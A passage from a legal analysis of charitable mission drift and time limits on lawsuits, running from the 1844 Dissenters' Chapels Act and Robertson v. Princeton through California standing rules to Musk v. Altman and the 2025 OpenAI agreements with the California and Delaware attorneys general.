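The Hewley judgment put Unitarians across England and Ireland at risk of losing their chapels, and the government asked Parliament to protect them. In the House of Commons debate, published as UK Parliament's *Dissenters Chapels Bill*, the historian and politician Thomas Macaulay pointed to the money congregations had spent on their buildings. He said Unitarians in Exeter had preached in their chapel for eighty years and spent £2,000 on it. Those in Leeds had raised £4,000 for repairs but were afraid to mend a single pew in case they lost the building. He said the people who wanted to take over the chapels saw them only as places with a roof, while the families who used them had buried their relatives around them.

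This is an argument from prejudice, and Macaulay tied it to gradual change. The congregations had no written creed, and he thought their beliefs had changed almost without their noticing a difference between one Sunday's sermon and the next. He pointed out that some of the bill's opponents had drifted too. Wesleyan Methodists, in chapels built by their founder's followers, now held a form of communion service that he had called a sin.

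Sir Robert Inglis, who opposed the bill, gave the best reply. He argued that nobody watches a charitable trust as closely as an owner watches his field. An owner will complain if a stranger occupies his field, so a long silence suggests that the stranger has a right to be there. Inglis had just heard from a friend who did not know that he himself was a trustee of a particular chapel. With so little oversight, the few people on the spot could choose successors who agreed with them and change the whole trust "by little and little". On this view, silence is a poor reason to treat a change to a charity as accepted, because it mainly shows that few people were paying attention.

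Parliament passed the bill, which the Irish Statute Book lists as the *Nonconformists Chapels Act, 1844* and which is also called the Dissenters' Chapels Act. If a chapel's founding document did not specify what its ministers should teach, the Act treated the congregation's practice over the 25 years before a lawsuit as conclusive. The congregation could keep its building, burial ground and school, and go on teaching as it had. If the document did specify a doctrine, the founder's words prevailed, however long the congregation had taught something else.

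Under the Act, the effect of long acceptance thus depended on how carefully the founder had written the terms. A modern version of the rule would protect a donor who required in writing that a laboratory publish its research. It would give little protection to someone who relied on a general purpose such as developing AI for the public benefit, because the organization could use its own recent practice to show what those words allowed.

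Parliament limited the rule to chapels and property attached to them. It did not cover other charities, so the Hewley fund stayed with its new trustees. The rule also depended on the practice of the congregation, not that of the minister or the trustees. Sir William Follett, the attorney general, told the House that any member of a congregation could have a minister removed for preaching the wrong doctrine, so a change that lasted 25 years must have had the congregation's consent. The people who accepted the change were the people the chapel served. The High Court of Justice in Ireland was still applying the rule seventy years later, when it protected a Unitarian minister's annuity in *Re Hutchinson's Trusts* (1914).

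James made two objections that apply to any time limit on this kind of claim. First, suing over a chapel had been so slow and costly that few people could try it, and he thought it a mockery to penalize them for delay. He argued that Parliament should first have created a cheap and quick procedure and let it run for 25 years. Second, Unitarian preaching had kept changing, and by 1867 it was so different from that of twenty years earlier that he doubted whether the Act still protected the chapels. Although a congregation that changed once and then settled would eventually be safe, one that kept changing might never build up 25 years of the same practice.

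An AI company could have the same difficulty arguing that everyone had long accepted its structure. OpenAI announced its capped-profit company in 2019, agreed to a faster-growing limit on Microsoft's returns in 2023 and reorganized again in 2025, so even someone who had accepted the 2019 structure for years had accepted the 2025 one only briefly.

### Robertson v. Princeton

The best-known American suit over long-running mission drift began 41 years after the gift in dispute. In 1961 Charles and Marie Robertson gave $35 million to a foundation to support Princeton University's Woodrow Wilson School in preparing students for government careers, especially in foreign policy. By 2007 the money had grown to an estimated $880 million, according to *In Latest Chapter, Robertson Funds Are Now Slated for Trial, Judge Rules* (Hersh, 2007). The couple's children and other relatives sued in July 2002.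 They accused Princeton of misspending more than $200 million, according to a press release from their side published by National Review (2007).

In October 2007 Judge Neil Shuster of the New Jersey Superior Court issued 355 pages of rulings before trial. He cut $16 million, less than a tenth of the money in dispute, from the family's claim because they had sued too late over equipment costs they said Princeton had charged twice. The Daily Princetonian's *Princeton scores small wins with summary judgments* (2007) called this the family's only tangible loss.

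The age of the gift mattered less than one might expect, probably because the family were challenging how Princeton had spent the money over the years, not the creation of the foundation. Shuster was willing to compare individual expenses with the founding document, and he found that paying for a psychology professor, at least the way Princeton had done it, fell outside the foundation's purpose.

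Princeton argued from long acceptance. The foundation's board had approved a formula in 1965 for estimating the graduate program's cost, because everyone understood that calculating it exactly each year would be impossible. According to Princeton University's *Excerpts from Princeton's March 13 filings* (2006), the family were singling out charges and ignoring the credits that offset them. If so, the charges had never been wrong, and the family's delay did not matter.

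A board's approval is weaker evidence of acceptance when the accused party controls the board. Princeton appointed four of the foundation's seven trustees, according to Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Robertson case cleared for trial*. The Washington Examiner's *Princeton faces trial on charges of violating donor intent* reports that Shuster also ruled that deliberately hiding important spending information from the board would be disloyal. This also matters for laches and acquiescence, because trustees cannot accept an expense hidden from them. Many AI organizations have the same weakness. When a nonprofit's directors also run the company it controls, their approval of the company's plans is weak evidence that anyone independent agreed.

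The parties settled in December 2008, before a trial. About $40 million went toward the family's legal costs, and $50 million plus interest went to a new foundation that would prepare students for government service. Princeton kept the rest of the endowment. The case shows that a claim over a forty-year-old gift can survive long enough to bring a large settlement. It does not show that such a claim can win, because no court decided whether Princeton had abandoned the purpose of the gift. The family also had the advantage that the endowment still existed, unlike Musk's donations.

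### Whether a donor's silence can bind the public

The usual reply to a laches defense in a charity case is that the purpose belongs to the public. In CBS News' *Princeton Donors Want Their Millions Back*, Seth Lapidow, a lawyer for the Robertsons, said that Princeton was only the instrument of the gift, which "was to the American public". If so, one family's silence should not take away the public's rights, any more than one resident's silence should let a developer build on a public park.

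James went further, arguing that even founders could not change a charity's purpose once they had settled property on it. Later donors had less right to change it, he said, and people who had merely used and repaired the building for generations had the least. Follett did not dispute the basic rule. He told the House of Commons that no lapse of time counted against the attorney general when he acted for the public, though it might count against private members of a congregation.

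The argument that a donor's delay should not bar her claim is strong when she sues over a charity's general purpose. She is then asserting the public's interest, and her delay has little to do with whether the charity met its obligations to everyone else. The argument is weaker when she relies on a condition she attached to her own gift, because she chose the condition, knew whether the charity was meeting it, and could have released the charity from it. Musk's claim was mostly of the second kind, since it rested on the terms of his own donations.

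Accepting the argument in full would create the problem that Macaulay described, because the harm to people who relied on a change is the same whether the claim belongs to a donor or to the public. A sensible compromise is to let the claim go ahead but consider the delay when choosing the remedy. For example, a judge might leave an old transaction in place and require the company to pay the charity a fair price for what it received.

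### Orders about future conduct

Laches seems a better reason for refusing to undo the past than for refusing to stop a continuing wrong. A donor's delay in suing clearly harms a charity that must repay money it spent eight years ago. The delay does much less harm to a charity that must only start publishing its research next month, because it can keep everything it gained from the years of secrecy.

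Delaware law draws this line less clearly. Holland, quoting an earlier decision, described laches as applying to suits "to prevent or correct" a wrong, which covers both kinds of order. The Sinovac investor asked for an injunction and lost the whole case. In *Levey*, the trial judge at first let Levey pursue his share of the profits the firms had paid out in the three years before he sued. The judge later dismissed that claim too, because it depended on whether Levey still owned part of the firms, a question he could have raised years earlier. The Delaware Supreme Court reversed the dismissal because of his earlier efforts to sue, so the case does not settle whether laches can bar the recent part of a continuing claim.

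A donor probably has a better chance of getting a court to order the charity to publish new research than to order it to give up the company, since she could have objected to the company when the charity created it. But investors may have bought shares in the company because it had exclusive rights to all future research. If a judge ordered the charity to publish everything from next month, the company might collapse just as surely as if the judge had cancelled its original license. The judge could reduce the harm by giving the company time to adjust, or by limiting the order to research the company had not yet paid for.

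The Robertsons asked for both kinds of remedy. They wanted repayment, and they wanted the court to rewrite the foundation's charter so that Princeton would no longer control the money or be the only charity it could support, as Princeton University reported during the pretrial hearings. The ruling on the limitations period reduced the repayment claim by $16 million. The request to rewrite the charter was more important to the future of the $880 million endowment, and the family were still pursuing it when Judge Shuster cleared the case for trial. By then he had made that request harder to win. Princeton University's *Selected excerpts posted from preliminary rulings* quotes him calling the charter "clear and unambiguous" in directing the foundation's money to Princeton alone, although he left open whether the university was the gift's only beneficiary.

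The 1844 Act went further than laches can. Under the Act, 25 years of practice settled what a congregation could properly teach from then on. A court that applies laches refuses to help a particular claimant, but it does not declare that the defendant was right. An AI company that defeats a donor's suit through laches therefore gets no permission to depart from its founding purpose, which stays the same, and another claimant whose own delay does not bar the claim may still be able to sue.

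## Who may sue a charity, and how that right is lost over time

Charity law gives very few people standing to sue, and some of them lose it when they leave the charity or die. If a claimant waits too long, often nobody else can sue instead.

### Why so few people can sue

Beneficiaries of a private trust can protect their own interests, but usually no member of the public can represent everyone else who benefits from a charity. Under early common law, the attorney general was responsible for representing them, and American states have kept this arrangement.

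Courts have mostly kept other people from suing charities, to protect the charities from harassment. If anyone could sue, a hospital might have to spend its donations on lawyers whenever a neighbor disliked its plans. Traditionally, courts excluded donors too. In *Hardt v. Vitae Foundation*, a Missouri case in CALI's casebook chapter *Supervision/Enforcement of Charitable Trusts*, the judges repeated the old view that a donor keeps only a sentimental interest in a gift.

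These limits leave most enforcement to the state attorney general, who has many other duties. *A Charitable Catch-22*, a law journal article about California, argues that charitable gifts cannot realistically be a priority for the attorney general. In *Turner v. Victoria* (2023), California Chief Justice Guerrero wrote that the state has more than 110,000 registered charities with over $850 billion in assets.

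California has therefore let a few more people in. Section 5142 of its Corporations Code lists those who may sue over a breach of a charitable trust:

- the charity itself, or one of its members suing in its name
- an officer
- a director
- a person with a "reversionary, contractual, or property interest" in the assets (a reversionary interest is a right to get property back)
- the attorney general, or a relator, meaning a private person whom the attorney general permits to sue in the state's name

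Ordinary employees and the public are not on the list, and donors are on it only if they kept one of the interests in the fourth item. Courts also allow suits by people with a "special interest" in a trust, and much of the argument over donors is about whether they have such an interest.

### Three trustees of an osteopathic college

California's modern rule comes from the dispute over the osteopathic college that its trustees decided to turn into a conventional medical school. Osteopathic medicine put special emphasis on the muscles and skeleton and on treatment by hand. Traynor (1964), in *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians & Surgeons*, set out the steps that the complaint described, all of them in 1961:

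- On May 24 the board resolved to take the word "osteopathic" out of the college's name and to seek approval from the American Medical Association.
- On June 5 it resolved to apply to the association of conventional medical colleges and to rename itself the California College of Medicine.
- On November 8 it approved an agreement to help remove the distinction between osteopaths and other fully licensed doctors.

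Three of the 26 trustees sued the other 23. The attorney general had refused to make them relators. He told the court that he did not know whether the college was diverting its assets, but that the changes would not harm the public interest. The trial court dismissed the case, partly because it thought the three had no right to sue.

The California Supreme Court reversed. Traynor reasoned that trustees are unlikely to harass a charity, because they are few and managing it is their job. They are also the most likely to notice a breach, while an attorney general may never hear of it or may not understand its importance. Traynor also found that the attorney general had applied the wrong test by asking whether the changes were bad for the public instead of whether the college was using its assets for the purpose for which it had received them. Justice McComb dissented, arguing that the legislature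 had given this power to the attorney general alone and had left a 1954 decision saying so in place for ten years.

*Holt* helps people who want to challenge drift early. Changing a name or applying for accreditation does not change what a college teaches, but the court considered the steps together and held that, if the allegations were true, they threatened the college's purpose. The trustees therefore did not have to wait until the college stopped teaching osteopathy to sue.

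But the majority took all these steps in less than six months, as parts of one plan. Trustees who watched a college replace one osteopathy course a year would have had much less evidence to bring to court. Even in *Holt*, the majority argued that the two kinds of medicine hardly differed and that the articles allowed the college to teach every branch of health care. The court left that dispute for trial. It did not have to consider whether the suit was late, because it ruled just over three years after the first resolution.

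### Directors who lose their seats

A director who sues her fellow directors may soon lose her seat on the board. Debra Turner was a director of the Conrad Prebys Foundation, which her late partner had created. His separate family trust was to pass its remaining money to the foundation. When his son prepared to contest the trust, its trustee, who was also on the foundation's board, settled with him at a cost of $15 million, including taxes. Turner was the only director who had opposed a settlement.

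In May 2017 she sued the four other directors for breach of charitable trust and self-dealing. At the board election that November, the four nominated one another and nobody nominated her. The trial court dismissed her claims because she was no longer a director, and the appeals court agreed.

The California Supreme Court unanimously reversed, holding that a director of a nonprofit public benefit corporation who sues under sections 5142, 5233 and 5223 of the Corporations Code and then loses her position "does not lose standing to continue litigating the suit". Section 5233 covers self-dealing, and section 5223 allows a court to remove directors for serious misconduct. Guerrero pointed out that the statutes limit who may "bring" a suit but do not require that person to remain a director. If they did, directors accused of wrongdoing could end the case by voting the plaintiff off the board.

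The holding protects only a director who sues while she is still in office. Once she has filed, she can continue the suit even if her colleagues remove her or she quits. But if she resigns before filing, even in protest, she can no longer sue as a director. The American Law Institute's newer Restatement on charitable nonprofits would also allow a suit by a former board member who lost her seat because she had tried to address the harm. The court mentioned this rule with approval but did not need to adopt it.

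Suppose a director's three-year term covers the second, third and fourth years of a ten-year drift in a charity's mission. She must decide whether to sue her colleagues while the evidence is still weak, because she will have left the board by the time it is strong. Charity boards usually choose their own new members, so her successor may well favor the new direction. Sir Robert Inglis had the same worry about chapel trustees in 1844.

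### Members, employees and the public

Some charities have voting members. In California, a member may sue in the charity's name under section 5710 if she was a member when at least part of the disputed transaction took place. She must also have asked the board to act, or explain why she did not. Because of the first condition, someone who joins late in a slow drift can challenge only the later steps.

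Members probably also have to stay members until the case ends. *Turner* left this question open, but under section 5710 no member's suit may be "instituted or maintained" unless the conditions are met. The court had earlier cited the same words in the law on shareholder suits as evidence that plaintiffs must keep their shares. Guerrero also cited decisions from Tennessee and New York that required continuous membership. If California follows them, a charity may be able to end a member's lawsuit by expelling her, if it has the power to do so. Many charities avoid the issue by having no members or, like the Prebys foundation, none except the directors.

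Employees have less protection than members. A chief executive may sue as an officer, but a researcher whose work the charity has stopped publishing usually may not. In *Warren v. Board of Regents*, a Georgia case in the CALI chapter, two accounting professors challenged an appointment to an endowed chair at the University of Georgia. They said an administrator had given the job to an unqualified friend, who had received more than $135,000. The court held that the professors had no special interest, even if they might have been eligible for the chair. It reasoned that a person who could benefit only if the trustees selected her cannot sue.

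The result would have been different if the trust had given particular people a preference. For example, graduates of a named school could sue a scholarship fund that was required to choose them first but ignored them. A broad mission, such as OpenAI's stated purpose of benefiting all of humanity, creates no such group, so no one can easily claim to be a more specific beneficiary than anyone else.

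Students have also failed to establish a right to sue. In *Russell v. Yale University*, divinity students objected to a plan to reorganize their school and demolish large parts of its buildings. A Connecticut appeals court said that students cannot challenge how a university is run unless they have suffered a special injury or a violation of their fundamental rights, so having chosen Yale for its divinity school was not enough.

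### Donors under the old rule and the new one

The Restatement of Trusts has changed its position on whether donors may sue. Section 391 of the second edition, from 1959, allowed suits by public officers, co-trustees and people with a special interest, but expressly ruled out the settlor and the settlor's heirs. Section 94 of the third edition, from 2012, also allows the settlor to sue. According to its commentary, a settlor has a special interest in the trust's purpose simply because she created the trust. The change was intended to respect donors' reasonable expectations and improve enforcement.

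A Restatement becomes law only where courts adopt it, and states differ widely in how they treat donors. The Connecticut Supreme Court stated the strict view in *Herzog Foundation v. University of Bridgeport* (1997), saying that at common law a donor could not enforce the terms of a completed gift unless she had "expressly reserved the right to do so". This applied whether the gift was outright or in trust.

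*Russell* shows how this rule applies long after a gift is made. John Sterling died in 1918 and left money for buildings at Yale, and some of it paid for the divinity school's quadrangle. When Yale approved its plan in 1996, one of his heirs sued alongside the students and some alumni donors. The court said that Sterling himself could not have sued if he had been alive, because his will had reserved no rights, so his heir could not sue either. The alumni lost because their gifts were unrestricted.

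A New York court reached the opposite result in 2001. In a 1971 letter, R. Brinkley Smithers promised a hospital $10 million for an alcoholism treatment center and kept a veto over its plans and staff appointments, according to Quimbee's *Smithers v. St. Luke's-Roosevelt Hospital Center*. He paid in installments, withholding some until he was satisfied that the hospital was keeping its word. After his death, the hospital decided to move the center and sell its building, as Nonprofit Law Blog's *Donor Enforcement of Charitable Gift Restrictions* recounts. His widow notified the attorney general, was dissatisfied with the response and sued on behalf of the estate.

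The appeals court let her continue, over one judge's vigorous dissent. It reasoned that a donor is better placed than the attorney general to watch over a gift. But Ellerin (2001), in *Smithers v. St. Luke's-Roosevelt Hospital Center*, wrote that the estate had standing "in the circumstances here present", and those were unusual because Smithers had negotiated detailed terms and kept a veto. A Connecticut court might also have found that he had reserved enough control to sue, at least during his lifetime. The two states may disagree more about what happens to the right to sue when the donor dies.

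California's main donor case supports donors less clearly than its result suggests. A charitable foundation had given $1 million for the UCLA professorship under an agreement that the money would go to the University of California, San Francisco, if UCLA broke the terms. In *L.B. Research & Education Foundation v. UCLA Foundation*, Vogel (2005) held that this made the gift a conditional contract and not a charitable trust, so the donor could sue. She added that the donor would have had standing even if the gift had created a trust, because the attorney general's power does not exclude the donor "in this type of case".

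The second statement was not necessary to the result, and Vogel did not explain whether she meant any restricted gift or only one that the recipient can forfeit. Twenty years later, Musk and OpenAI disagreed about which she meant.

### Musk's gifts through other organizations

Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018, so he could not sue as a director. The attorney general had also refused to make him a relator, so he had to rely on being a donor. In *Musk v. Altman*, Judge Gonzalez Rogers ruled in January 2026 that he had standing as the settlor of the alleged trust and as a person with a special interest in it. She found that this special interest and an "arguable quasi-contractual interest" also qualified him under section 5142.

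OpenAI argued that no California court had adopted the third Restatement's rule on settlors, and that a federal court must apply a state's existing law without predicting how it will change. In its view, *Holt* required a donor to have kept a right to get the property back, and Musk had said he had no such right. It cited two federal trial decisions that read *L.B. Research* the same way.

The judge answered that *Holt* had made the second Restatement part of California law and that California courts now treat the third as its updated version. She said they did not have to adopt it one provision at a time. She also noted that the donor in *L.B. Research* would not have got its money back, because the money was to go to another medical school.

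The judge's reading is reasonable, but a higher court could disagree. *Holt* recognizes that donors have an interest in how a charity uses their gifts. But the second Restatement expressly excluded settlors, so letting them sue reverses the old rule. OpenAI pointed out that the recent California decision she relied on most to support updating the rule was about a trust's possible beneficiaries, not its settlor.

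OpenAI's other main argument was that Musk had not given it the money. Most of his donations passed through donor-advised funds at Vanguard and Fidelity. A donor to such a fund gets an immediate tax deduction, but the fund then owns the money and does not have to follow the donor's recommendation about which charity should receive it. Musk's earliest gifts went through YC.org, which received donations for OpenAI before OpenAI had its own tax exemption.

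OpenAI relied on *Pinkert v. Schwab Charitable Fund*, a 2022 Ninth Circuit decision. Philip Pinkert had a donor-advised fund at Schwab and sued over fees he considered excessive, saying they left less money for him to direct to charities. The court held that he lacked standing under Article III of the Constitution, which requires anyone suing in federal court to have suffered an injury to a legally protected interest. OpenAI read the case to mean that a donor who gives up ownership and control in return for a tax deduction also gives up that interest. It thought Musk's position was even weaker than Pinkert's, because Musk was suing a charity that had received money from donor-advised funds rather than suing the funds themselves.

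Gonzalez Rogers thought this extended *Pinkert* too far, for three reasons. Musk was suing the charity that had allegedly broken the terms of his gift, while Pinkert was suing his fund over a side issue. Musk had used his right to recommend a recipient, and the funds had followed his advice, while Pinkert never had a right to advise on the money that paid the fees. Finally, the trial court in *Pinkert* had distinguished *L.B. Research* because Pinkert's gift carried no restriction. She added that OpenAI's rule would make a large share of charitable trusts harder to enforce.

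The judge was probably right about *Pinkert*. OpenAI took its broadest language from the trial court's decision in that case, but the Ninth Circuit ruled on the narrower ground that Schwab had not deprived Pinkert of any advisory right. OpenAI had a better argument about who created the trust. If Vanguard owned the money when it made the donation, Vanguard looks like the settlor, and OpenAI said there was no evidence that the funds had attached any conditions. OpenAI's tax filings and audited accounts also reported no restricted gifts. The judge treated Musk as the settlor because he had recommended the donations and the funds had made them. That describes what happened in practice, but it does not fully explain how he could attach binding conditions to money he no longer owned.

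Musk also said he had contributed his time, expertise and reputation. OpenAI replied that these were not property and so could not be held in trust. If OpenAI is right, a founder who works unpaid for years to build a charity gains no standing to sue from that work, although donating money might give standing.

The ruling does not bind other courts, and OpenAI can raise standing again if the Ninth Circuit hears Musk's appeal. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Musk Lawsuit Raised Key Questions Impacting the Future of Philanthropy* notes that donors still do not always have standing to enforce their wishes. The group has promoted a model bill in several states to change that.

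### Who finds out, and who can still sue

The people who notice mission drift first are often not the people who can sue over it later. In the earlier example, the Alder Institute, an invented charity, broke a donor's written condition that it publish her research when it granted its company a license in May 2021. Suppose it kept the license secret until September 2023, when it announced that it had stopped publishing. The table shows who could start a lawsuit in California, ignoring the limitations period.

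| Person | Learns of the license | Can she sue at that point? | Can she start a suit in January 2025? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director who left in 2020 | September 2023 | No | No |
| Director who opposed the license and left in December 2021 | May 2021 | Yes | No, though she could continue a suit she had filed before leaving |
| Researcher who was told not to publish | May 2021 | No | No |
| Donor with the written condition | September 2023 | Probably | Probably |
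| Director who joined in 2024 | 2024 | Yes | Yes |
| Member of the public | September 2023 | No | No |

In May 2021 only the second director both knew about the license and could sue over it. If she left without telling anyone, more than two years would pass before anyone outside the board could act. The donor could try to sue after the announcement, but in Connecticut she would probably have no standing unless she had reserved a right to enforce her condition.

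The director who joined in 2024 can apparently sue over a breach that occurred before she joined, because section 5142 does not say that a director must have been on the board at the time. But the limitations period may already have ended. If she sues to recover assets for Alder, Alder may argue that its own knowledge counts rather than hers, and it has known about the license since signing it. *Turner* was about standing and did not settle that question. Directors who approved the license also have little reason to appoint someone who might sue them over it.

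Insiders who cannot sue can still warn a donor, but a warning may also start the limitations period. One could easily have done so for Edwin and Karl Hardt, the plaintiffs in the Missouri case. In March 2001 they gave about $4.2 million from an estate to the Vitae Foundation, an anti-abortion charity, for advertising in ten television markets. Vitae's president signed a letter agreeing to their conditions. In August 2003 Sandra Faucher, who had presented the original proposal for Vitae, told the Hardts' lawyer that the charity was spending some of the money on administration. The president later described a "radically different" strategy focused on influential leaders and fundraising staff.

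The Hardts asked for accounts, and they sued in August 2008. The court held that they had no standing. A Missouri law let the settlor of a charitable trust enforce the trust, but it did not cover the Hardts' gift, which they had made directly to a charitable corporation. The judges told them to take their complaint to the attorney general. Under California law, they might have had standing and still lost, because a three-year deadline running from Faucher's call would have passed two years before they sued.

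Musk lost his standing as an insider before most of the disputed changes. He was a director and member of OpenAI until February 2018, when the for-profit company was only an idea. In April 2020 OpenAI filed an amended certificate of incorporation, which it later quoted in its motion. The original certificate said that OpenAI would "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable", while the amended one said only that it would seek to "distribute" the technology. A director who objected to that amendment could have tried to sue at once, as the trustees in *Holt* did. By then Musk could rely only on his donations, and the judge did not rule until 2026, after full argument, that they were enough to give him standing.

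## What attorneys general can do when private claims are too late

The state does not lose its own claim when a donor sues too late. The verdict against Musk concerned what he knew and when he knew it, so it does not bind the attorneys general of California, where OpenAI does most of its work, or Delaware, its legal home. California's Government Code section 12598 gives the attorney general the main responsibility for supervising charitable trusts. Section 12591 bars courts from modifying or ending a charitable trust unless the attorney general is a party to the case. This ensures the attorney general is involved when a charity asks a judge to release it from its purpose, but not necessarily when the charity changes without going to court.

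### How long the state has

California's attorney general has ten years to sue over a breach of a charitable trust. The legislature enacted this period in 1965, according to the *2011 California Code* (2011). *Government Code section 12596* now also applies the same period to violations of the charity supervision law and the nonprofit corporation law.

The ten-year period starts when the claim accrues, as a donor's shorter period does, so an attorney general also has to decide when a slow change became a breach. The section's rule for charitable trusts has no provision for late discovery of a breach. A court might still allow extra time if the charity hid what it did.

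Under an older rule, the state had no deadline for suing. Lawyers call the rule *nullum tempus*, from a Latin maxim meaning that no time runs against the king, and Follett relied on it in the 1844 debate on Unitarian chapels. It is meant to keep the public from losing its rights because officials were slow. A legislature can override the rule by setting a deadline for the state, so California's ten-year deadline limits the attorney general even though it gives the office an advantage over donors. Many American courts also confine the rule to suits that enforce a public right. A state that sues over an ordinary commercial contract, or is only the nominal plaintiff in a private dispute, may have to meet the usual deadline.

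English law gives a beneficiary six years to sue over most breaches of trust, under section 21(3) of the Limitation Act 1980. Lawyers cite *Attorney General v Cocke*, a 1988 High Court decision by Mr Justice Harman, for the view that this limit does not apply to the attorney general, because a charitable trust has no beneficiary in the sense the section requires. On that view, an English attorney general could challenge all of a drift that began twenty years ago, including the earliest breaches. A judge might still refuse a remedy. In *Henchley v Thompson* (2017), which cites *Cocke*, the High Court held that it has discretion over whether to order a trustee to account for the trust's assets.

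### The ten years applied to OpenAI

Suppose that OpenAI's transfer of its staff and intellectual property to its new company was a breach, that the breach was complete when OpenAI announced the company on March 11, 2019, and that discovering it later does not change the deadline. California's attorney general then has until March 11, 2029, to sue. A donor with three years from the same date would have run out of time in March 2022. The 2029 deadline also depends on the California statute applying to a Delaware nonprofit. Under the state's 2025 agreement with OpenAI, it does if the nonprofit does business or holds assets in California.

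Other starting dates give the attorney general longer.

| Possible start of the ten years | Date | Last date to sue |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI announces the company | March 11, 2019 | March 11, 2029 |
| OpenAI removes the open-source commitment from its certificate | April 2020 | April 2030 |
| OpenAI reports the new structure to the attorney general | November 30, 2020 | November 30, 2030 |
| Microsoft makes its third investment | January 2023 | January 2033 |
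| The nonprofit's board removes Altman and then takes him back | November 2023 | November 2033 |

The November 2020 date comes from a filing that OpenAI cited in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. The date would matter only if the limitations period started when his office learned of the change. Even then, a court might use the 2019 public announcement instead.

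OpenAI was answering a group of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations that had asked Bonta to sue. Their *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) called the 2019 structure "technically acceptable" because the nonprofit's board kept clear control of the company. The petition argued that this control failed in November 2023, when people with a financial interest in the company forced the board to reverse its decision to fire Altman. OpenAI replied that nearly all its employees had supported Altman and that there was no reason to doubt their sincerity.

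The 2019 claim, which expires first, is also hard to prove. OpenAI says an independent valuation found that the nonprofit received a stake in the company equal to the fair market value of what it transferred. An attorney general would have to show that the valuation was wrong, or that the nonprofit's control was never real. The petition's argument about 2023 avoids that problem and leaves the state four more years to sue.

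Musk had to treat the early steps as harmless in order to explain why he had waited to sue. California's attorney general does not have to do that before March 2029, because every date in the table is still within the ten-year limit. The state can argue that the breach began in 2019 and grew worse, or that it began only in 2023.

### Why California would not let Musk sue in its name

Musk and Shivon Zilis asked Bonta's office to let them sue in the state's name as relators. Relator status might have given Musk ten years to sue instead of three, which would have avoided the deadline he was later found to have missed. But section 12596 refers to suits "brought by the Attorney General", and OpenAI would have argued that a suit run by a rival businessman did not qualify.

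The office refused in a letter served on April 14, 2025, according to OpenAI's *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025), a court filing. Caitlin Noble, a supervising deputy attorney general, wrote that Musk appeared to want the charitable assets for his own use and that a relator normally "has no personal stake in the relief sought", as MLex's *California AG refuses Musk requests to sue Altman, OpenAI* (2025) reports. The office also said it did not see how Musk's action served the state's public interest, according to Reuters' *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2025). When Musk's side asked again, Noble replied that the law provided no basis for reconsideration, MLex's *Musk won't get do-over on California AG joining suit against OpenAI* (2025) reports.

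These reasons would apply less strongly to a donor who did not own a competing AI company. But the rule about personal stakes makes private enforcement harder in general. A donor has to show her own interest in the gift to sue in her own name, but has to show that she wants nothing for herself if she sues in the state's name. A donor who asks only that the charity obey the terms of her gift could probably meet both tests.

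### From investigation to agreement

Delaware and California were already examining OpenAI when California turned Musk down. OpenAI had planned to remove its business from the nonprofit's control, and Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, began a review on October 9, 2024, in response to news of the plan. On December 6, a California deputy attorney general wrote to OpenAI to ask how it would transfer assets out of the charity, and cited the clause that irrevocably dedicates those assets to its charitable purpose (CalMatters, 2025).

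On December 30, 2024, Jennings filed a brief in *Musk v. Altman*. She took no position on Musk's request for an order stopping the conversion. She told the judge that Delaware was reviewing the plan's effect on the charity's purpose, the directors' compliance with their duties and the fairness of the price, and that she would seek an injunction herself if necessary. Musk's side welcomed the review but said it came too late and could not protect their own interests, according to *Musk Says Delaware's Sudden Interest In OpenAI Comes Too Late* (Mealey's, 2025).

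In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. Bonta's office signed an agreement with OpenAI that October, published as the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). Jennings issued a statement that she did not object, on conditions set out in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The two sets of conditions overlap heavily. The main ones are:

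- The nonprofit alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them. In California's version, this lasts as long as the nonprofit holds a special class of shares, called Class N.
- On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission and must ignore stockholders' financial interests.
- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit and can stop the release of a model even if it meets the company's own risk thresholds. Its chair may not sit on the company's board.
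- Within a year, at least two of the nonprofit's directors, including that chair, must not serve on the company's board.
- The company must give the nonprofit access to its research, technology and staff. California's version makes this free of charge and lets the nonprofit's board decide what it reasonably needs.
- The company must publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year, and its senior staff must be available to meet California's lawyers every quarter.
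- The nonprofit must give California 21 days' written notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change to the company's mission, a reduction in its own rights or a move out of the state.

The safety condition partly fixes a weakness of ordinary PBCs, whose directors may balance the mission against profit. Not For Private Gain, which had opposed the original plan, wrote in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) that the two states had won 20 concessions. The group called the result a substantial improvement, though still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission.

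Others thought the conditions were too weak. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the company. That is an overstatement, since the board fired Altman in 2023, but the episode also shows how weak its formal power was in practice. *The end of OpenAI's nonprofit era*, a critique of the deal, quotes a condition that requires most of the company's directors to be independent but lets the company's own board decide who qualifies.

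### Whether the agreements prevent a later suit

California's attorney general promised not to object to OpenAI's 2025 recapitalization, on the condition that the information OpenAI gave him was accurate and left out no important facts, and that no material change had made it out of date. If he later learned that OpenAI had concealed a side agreement with an investor, for example, he could argue that the promise no longer bound him.

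The promise does not cover older events. The agreement does not determine either side's rights over "any other transaction or litigation", and the attorney general reserves all rights. A suit over the 2019 transfer or the 2023 Microsoft deal therefore remains possible. The California agreement does not try to clear OpenAI's past conduct, which Musk's lawyer Marc Toberoff said the attorneys general "cannot sanitize" with a deal, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025).

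In practice, a suit over the 2019 transfer has become less likely. Bonta's office spent months examining OpenAI and then accepted a structure built on the company OpenAI had formed in 2019. A judge would want to know why the state had let new investors rely on that structure. The attorney general could answer that the state had said in the agreement that it was waiving nothing. That might protect the claim, but it would not make the transfer easier to undo.

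In its promise, California did not approve how the nonprofit will use its control in the future. If the nonprofit's board let the company ignore the mission in 2028, for example, the attorney general could sue over that new breach and would have a new ten-year period to do so.

### What would count as a breach

Several conditions are easy to check. The second director who serves only on the nonprofit's board had to be in place by late October 2026, and a year without a public report would be an obvious breach. The conditions that depend on judgment are much harder to enforce against gradual change.

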